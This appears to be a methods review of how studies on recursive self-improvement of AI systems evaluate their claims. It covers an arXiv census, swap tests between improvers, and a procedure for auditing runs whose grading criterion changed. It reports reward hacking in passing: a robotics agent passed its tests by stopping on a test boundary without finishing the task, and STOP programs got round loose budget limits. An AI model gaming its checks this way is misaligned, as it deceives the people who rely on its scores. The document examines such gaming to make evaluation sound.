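Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims in their census of studies on recursive self-improvement. They use *audit* for an evaluation that does not influence the search's choices, and *improver* for the part of a system that proposes modifications.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence often offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| Product: the final system is better than the first | An audit of both on tasks unused for selection, with equal budgets and a grader that doesn't share the search judge's errors | A higher score from the tests or judge that guided the search |
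| Accumulation: gains built up over rounds | Audited scores for the version kept in each round, all on one fixed set of tasks | The search's own scores for each round, or an audit of the final version only |
| Repeatability: the loop succeeds again | Two or more complete reruns, each with an audit, and the spread between them | Repeated tests of one finished system |
| Improver gain: a later improver produces better successors | Old and new improvers started from the same version with the same budget | A better final system, a longer run, or the mere ability to edit the improver |
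| Compounding: improver gains are growing | Several such comparisons over a stated period, with the total cost | Scores that rise faster and faster, or a few successful rounds |

A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the first three claims. Conversely, a later improver can be better than an earlier one even if gains shrank during its run, because a system near its performance limit is harder to improve.

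*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which has two loops. An inner agent writes and tests code for AI research tasks, and an outer agent rewrites the inner one. In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The search kept seven of them, and the best agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

That curve could not have fallen, because it shows the highest grade so far. Chen and colleagues work out what a search of this kind would report if no proposal were any better than the original and the scores differed only by independent noise. Proposal number i beats everything before it with probability 1/(i + 1), so the expected number of acceptances among 99 proposals is

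1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final score would exceed the first by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would be enough to explain the whole rise in the grade. Seven acceptances are somewhat more than chance would produce, but two further runs of AIDE² accepted only two and four rewrites.

Four benchmarks that had no influence on the run provide better evidence for the product claim. The final agent beat the initial one on all four, and it matched or exceeded an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. It is less clear that gains accumulated, since the agent from step 47 did better than the final agent on two of the benchmarks and worse on the other two. Two further runs provide evidence on repeatability, but the benchmark comparison covers only agents from the first run. The curve is not evidence that the run produced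 a better improver, because the engineers' agent drove the outer loop throughout.

The criterion also changed slightly during the run. The scoring script for one task marked every test case as failed whenever a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent repaired the broken evaluation when it could have exploited it. But versions with the patch are graded more leniently than versions without it, so part of their higher grade may come from the repair. The four outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

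### What researchers report

To find out how often researchers provide the evidence in the table, Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 173 records up to 17 October 2026. Of these, 114 described a loop that the researchers had run and evaluated, and in 90 the researchers called their own system recursively self-improving. The count includes studies whose loops failed.

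Of the 90 studies, 81 tested the final system on something beyond the development tasks, but only 54 (60% of the 90) clearly used tasks that played no part in selection. In 14 others, the researchers also used the test tasks to make choices, such as which version to report. Another 5 held back only some of the tasks, and 8 didn't explain how the two sets were related.

Forty-five studies claimed that gains accumulated, and 27 of them audited several rounds. Only 7 reported the search's scores and the audit's scores for the same rounds, which readers need to see whether the two diverge. Twenty of the 90 studies (22%) audited two or more complete reruns, while 66 reported a single run or didn't give the number of runs.

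The gap was widest for claims about the improver. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 offered some related comparison, and in 22 of those the proposed method did better. But only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with matched budgets. Three more used the same starting point without stating that the budgets matched. The others mostly compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, or froze a different component, such as the evaluator.

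The audits that do exist show why the search's own scores are not enough. Twenty-four of the 114 studies reported gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an audit. In one robotics project, modifications kept passing their tests over 123 rounds while the robot never completed the target task. The test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on its surface. In another project, a system for reading electrocardiograms cut its error rate on the feedback examples from 40% to 21% in three rounds, but its successive gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4.

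The language model that proposed the classifications made many mistakes. To check it, a person classified a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the model's answers. A third reader, who didn't know which answers came from whom, settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174. Among the 22 self-described recursive systems in the checked sample, 45% had a test kept separate from selection and 14% had audited reruns, compared with 60% and 22% in the full census. The published percentages are therefore probably too high.

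A person also classified the improver comparisons independently, so that part is more reliable, but 4 out of 26 is a small count, with a 95% interval from 6% to 34%. The search missed work that doesn't use the phrase, although 20 well-known studies chosen by another survey showed a similar pattern. The census records what researchers reported, so a missing rerun does not mean the loop would have failed a second time.

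### The swap test

When a run edits its own improver, each improver works only on the version that exists at the time. Chen and colleagues give an example of why this is a problem, using two versions, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new improver would look eight times as good, even though both improvers are equally good. Longer runs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because nobody tries the new improver on A.

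A *swap test* supplies the missing observation. Write g(s, I) for the expected audited gain when improver I works on version s with a fixed budget. A later improver I′ is better than I from that starting point if

g(s, I′) > g(s, I)

The two improvers have to start from versions that are identical in every other respect. Versions with equal scores can still differ, as A and B show. If the new improver comes with its own judge, a grader that neither improver controls has to score both sets of successors. Otherwise, the test will have the same problem of changing criteria.

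MetaRSI, one of the four studies in the census, made two copies of a released system. The original improver raised one copy's score by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the other's by 7.2 with the same budget. Comparing a run with a changing improver to a run with a frozen one instead tests whether letting the improver change was worthwhile over the whole run. But the two runs soon reach different versions, so a gap between them may come from the versions the improvers were working on. Pu and colleagues also recommend accounting separately for total computation, since a better improver may have taken more computation to produce than it will ever save.

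An early example of the swap test comes from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Their improver is a short program that takes a solution to some task, asks a language model for better ones, and returns the solution with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

L is the language model, which stays the same, and û scores an improver by the quality of its solutions to a set of tasks. The main task was to work out a hidden rule about ten-bit strings from examples, some of which were mislabeled. Zelikman and colleagues gave each round's improver the same crude starting solution and tested the resulting solutions on 50 new instances.

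Average performance over five runs rose during the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved by at least 3%. One of the better GPT-4 improvers also beat the seed improver on five new tasks, by 1.5 to 54 points.

These results are evidence that the improver got better on small programming problems when it used GPT-4. They don't show that the gains compound, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that is better at such tasks may not be better at improving itself. The budget also has to be enforced, because in their early trials, when the limits on calls to the language model were only loosely enforced, programs that ignored them scored higher and the search selected them as better improvers.

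Srikanth and colleagues also ran a swap test on AIDE². They started six searches from the agent that the first run had reached at step 47. This self-improved agent drove the outer loop in three of the searches, and the engineers' agent drove it in the other three. After 50 steps, the average grades were 0.780 with the self-improved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The self-improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much to establish a difference in speed or in the result.

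Srikanth and colleagues rightly call the test inconclusive. It revealed no obvious loss of ability, but it doesn't show that the two agents are equally good. If final grades varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, each agent would need about 32 runs for a true difference of 0.005 to reach two standard errors. The grades also came from the benchmark that guided the six searches, so a firmer conclusion would need tests of each search's final agent outside that benchmark. Srikanth and colleagues considered the extra runs and tests too expensive.

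### How to audit a lineage whose criterion changed

When the criterion has changed during a run, the reported scores cannot support even the product claim. The following procedure combines the checks from earlier sections:

1. Recover every version of the criterion, with its tasks, judge, settings and acceptance rule, and find out when each applied and who approved the change.
2. Choose frozen versions of the system, at least the first, the last, and the one in place at each change. Run them again under the same conditions, or regrade their saved outputs if only the judge changed.
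3. Fill in a cross-scoring table with an interval for each comparison. Leave a cell blank if nobody can measure it.
4. Add a protected reference, meaning tasks or human labels that the search has never used and that people fix before they see any results.
5. Inspect the decisions that flip. These are outputs that pass under one criterion and fail under another, and modifications that the search accepted but another criterion would have rejected.
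6. Word the claim so that it covers only the versions, criteria and tasks in the table.

The reference is needed because re-scoring under the search's own criteria can't reveal a fault that they all share.

A reference whose grader shares the fault is not much better. Chen and colleagues show that, if the audit's other errors average zero, then on average

audited gain − true gain = λ × (b_final − b_first)

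where b is the amount by which the search's judge overrates a version and λ is the share of that bias that the audit's grader has too. If the judge overrates the final version by 12 points and the first by 2, an audit with λ = 0.6 overstates the gain by 6 points. A judge from another model family may still have a high λ, as Zhou's judges did when they accepted the same wrong answers. To estimate λ, people need some outputs with verdicts they can trust, for example from running the programs.

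The table below uses invented data to show three lineages that look the same in their original reports. In each, the first version scored 50% under criterion K1 and the final version scored 71% under its replacement, K2. K1 and K2 are judges that grade the same outputs. Each score is based on 400 tasks, and the brackets show the change and its 95% interval, in percentage points.

| Lineage | Under K1, first to final | Under K2, first to final | Protected reference, first to final |
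|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% → 63% (+13 ± 7) | 57% → 71% (+14 ± 7) | 41% → 54% (+13 ± 7) |
| B | 50% → 51% (+1 ± 7) | 70% → 71% (+1 ± 6) | 44% → 45% (+1 ± 7) |
| C | 50% → 45% (−5 ± 7) | 66% → 71% (+5 ± 6) | 47% → 49% (+2 ± 7) |

Lineage A made progress. The final version is better under both criteria and on the reference, and none of the three intervals includes zero. However, the reported gain of 21 points is too large, because the unmodified first version's score rises from 50% to 57% when K2 replaces K1. It would be fair to say that the final version beats the first by about 13 points on the reference, with an interval from 6 to 20. To claim that the gains accumulated, the auditors would also have to score versions from the middle of the run. If a version from just before the criterion changed scored 53% on the reference, for example, nearly all the progress would have come before the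 change.

In lineage B, the evidence supports only a change of criterion. Replacing the judge raises the first version's score from 50% to 70% without any modification, which accounts for 20 of the 21 points. The auditors can report that they found no improvement, but they can't rule out a small one of up to 8 points on the reference.

The results for lineage C are inconclusive because all three intervals include zero. The final version may be worse under K1 and better under K2, or no different under either. Narrowing the intervals to about ±3 points would take roughly 2,100 tasks, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks and the auditors compare them task by task.

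Reading the outputs on which two criteria disagree can at least show which criterion deserves more trust. In lineage C, K1 passes 45% of the final version's 400 outputs and K2 passes 71%, so they disagree on at least 104. People can read a random sample of these. If most are sound, K1 was too strict and the result under K2 deserves more weight, although +5 ± 6 is still weak evidence. The auditors should also read outputs from the first version on which K1 and K2 disagree. If 10% of those are unsound, compared with 60% for the final version, the search has probably learned to exploit K2.

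### When old versions can no longer run

If some old versions no longer run, part of the table may be impossible to fill in. The claims people can still make then depend on what survives.

Saved outputs from the old version are the most useful evidence, because a new judge can still grade them. The saved set has to be complete or a random sample, since keeping only the best outputs would make the old version look better than it was.

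An incomplete set of old answers can sometimes be enough to show progress. Suppose that 300 of an old version's 400 answers are still available and that 150 of them pass under the new criterion. The old version's full score is then between 37.5% and 62.5%, depending on the missing 100. A final version that scores 71% on the same tasks did better even if every missing answer would have passed.

If the code is still available but its language model isn't, people can run the old and new code on another model. This compares the two programs, not the original systems, and the change of model could reverse the result. In STOP, for example, self-modification improved results with GPT-4 but made them worse with GPT-3.5. Zelikman and colleagues used dated versions of the OpenAI models to make their work easier to repeat, and they list the possible withdrawal of a closed model as a limitation.

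If the earliest version that still runs comes from the middle of the lineage, the claim of progress can start there. For example, evaluators can soundly claim that the latest version is better than version 4 under the present criterion, even if they know nothing about versions 0 to 3. If only old scores remain, they can report the gains within each epoch under the criterion used at the time, but they can't combine those gains into a measure of progress across epochs.

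Claims that the improver itself got better are harder to support after the fact. A swap test requires the old improver to produce new successors from a chosen starting version, and records of its past work can't replace them. Researchers who expect to make such a claim therefore have to run the test while the old improver still works, or keep everything it needs to run.
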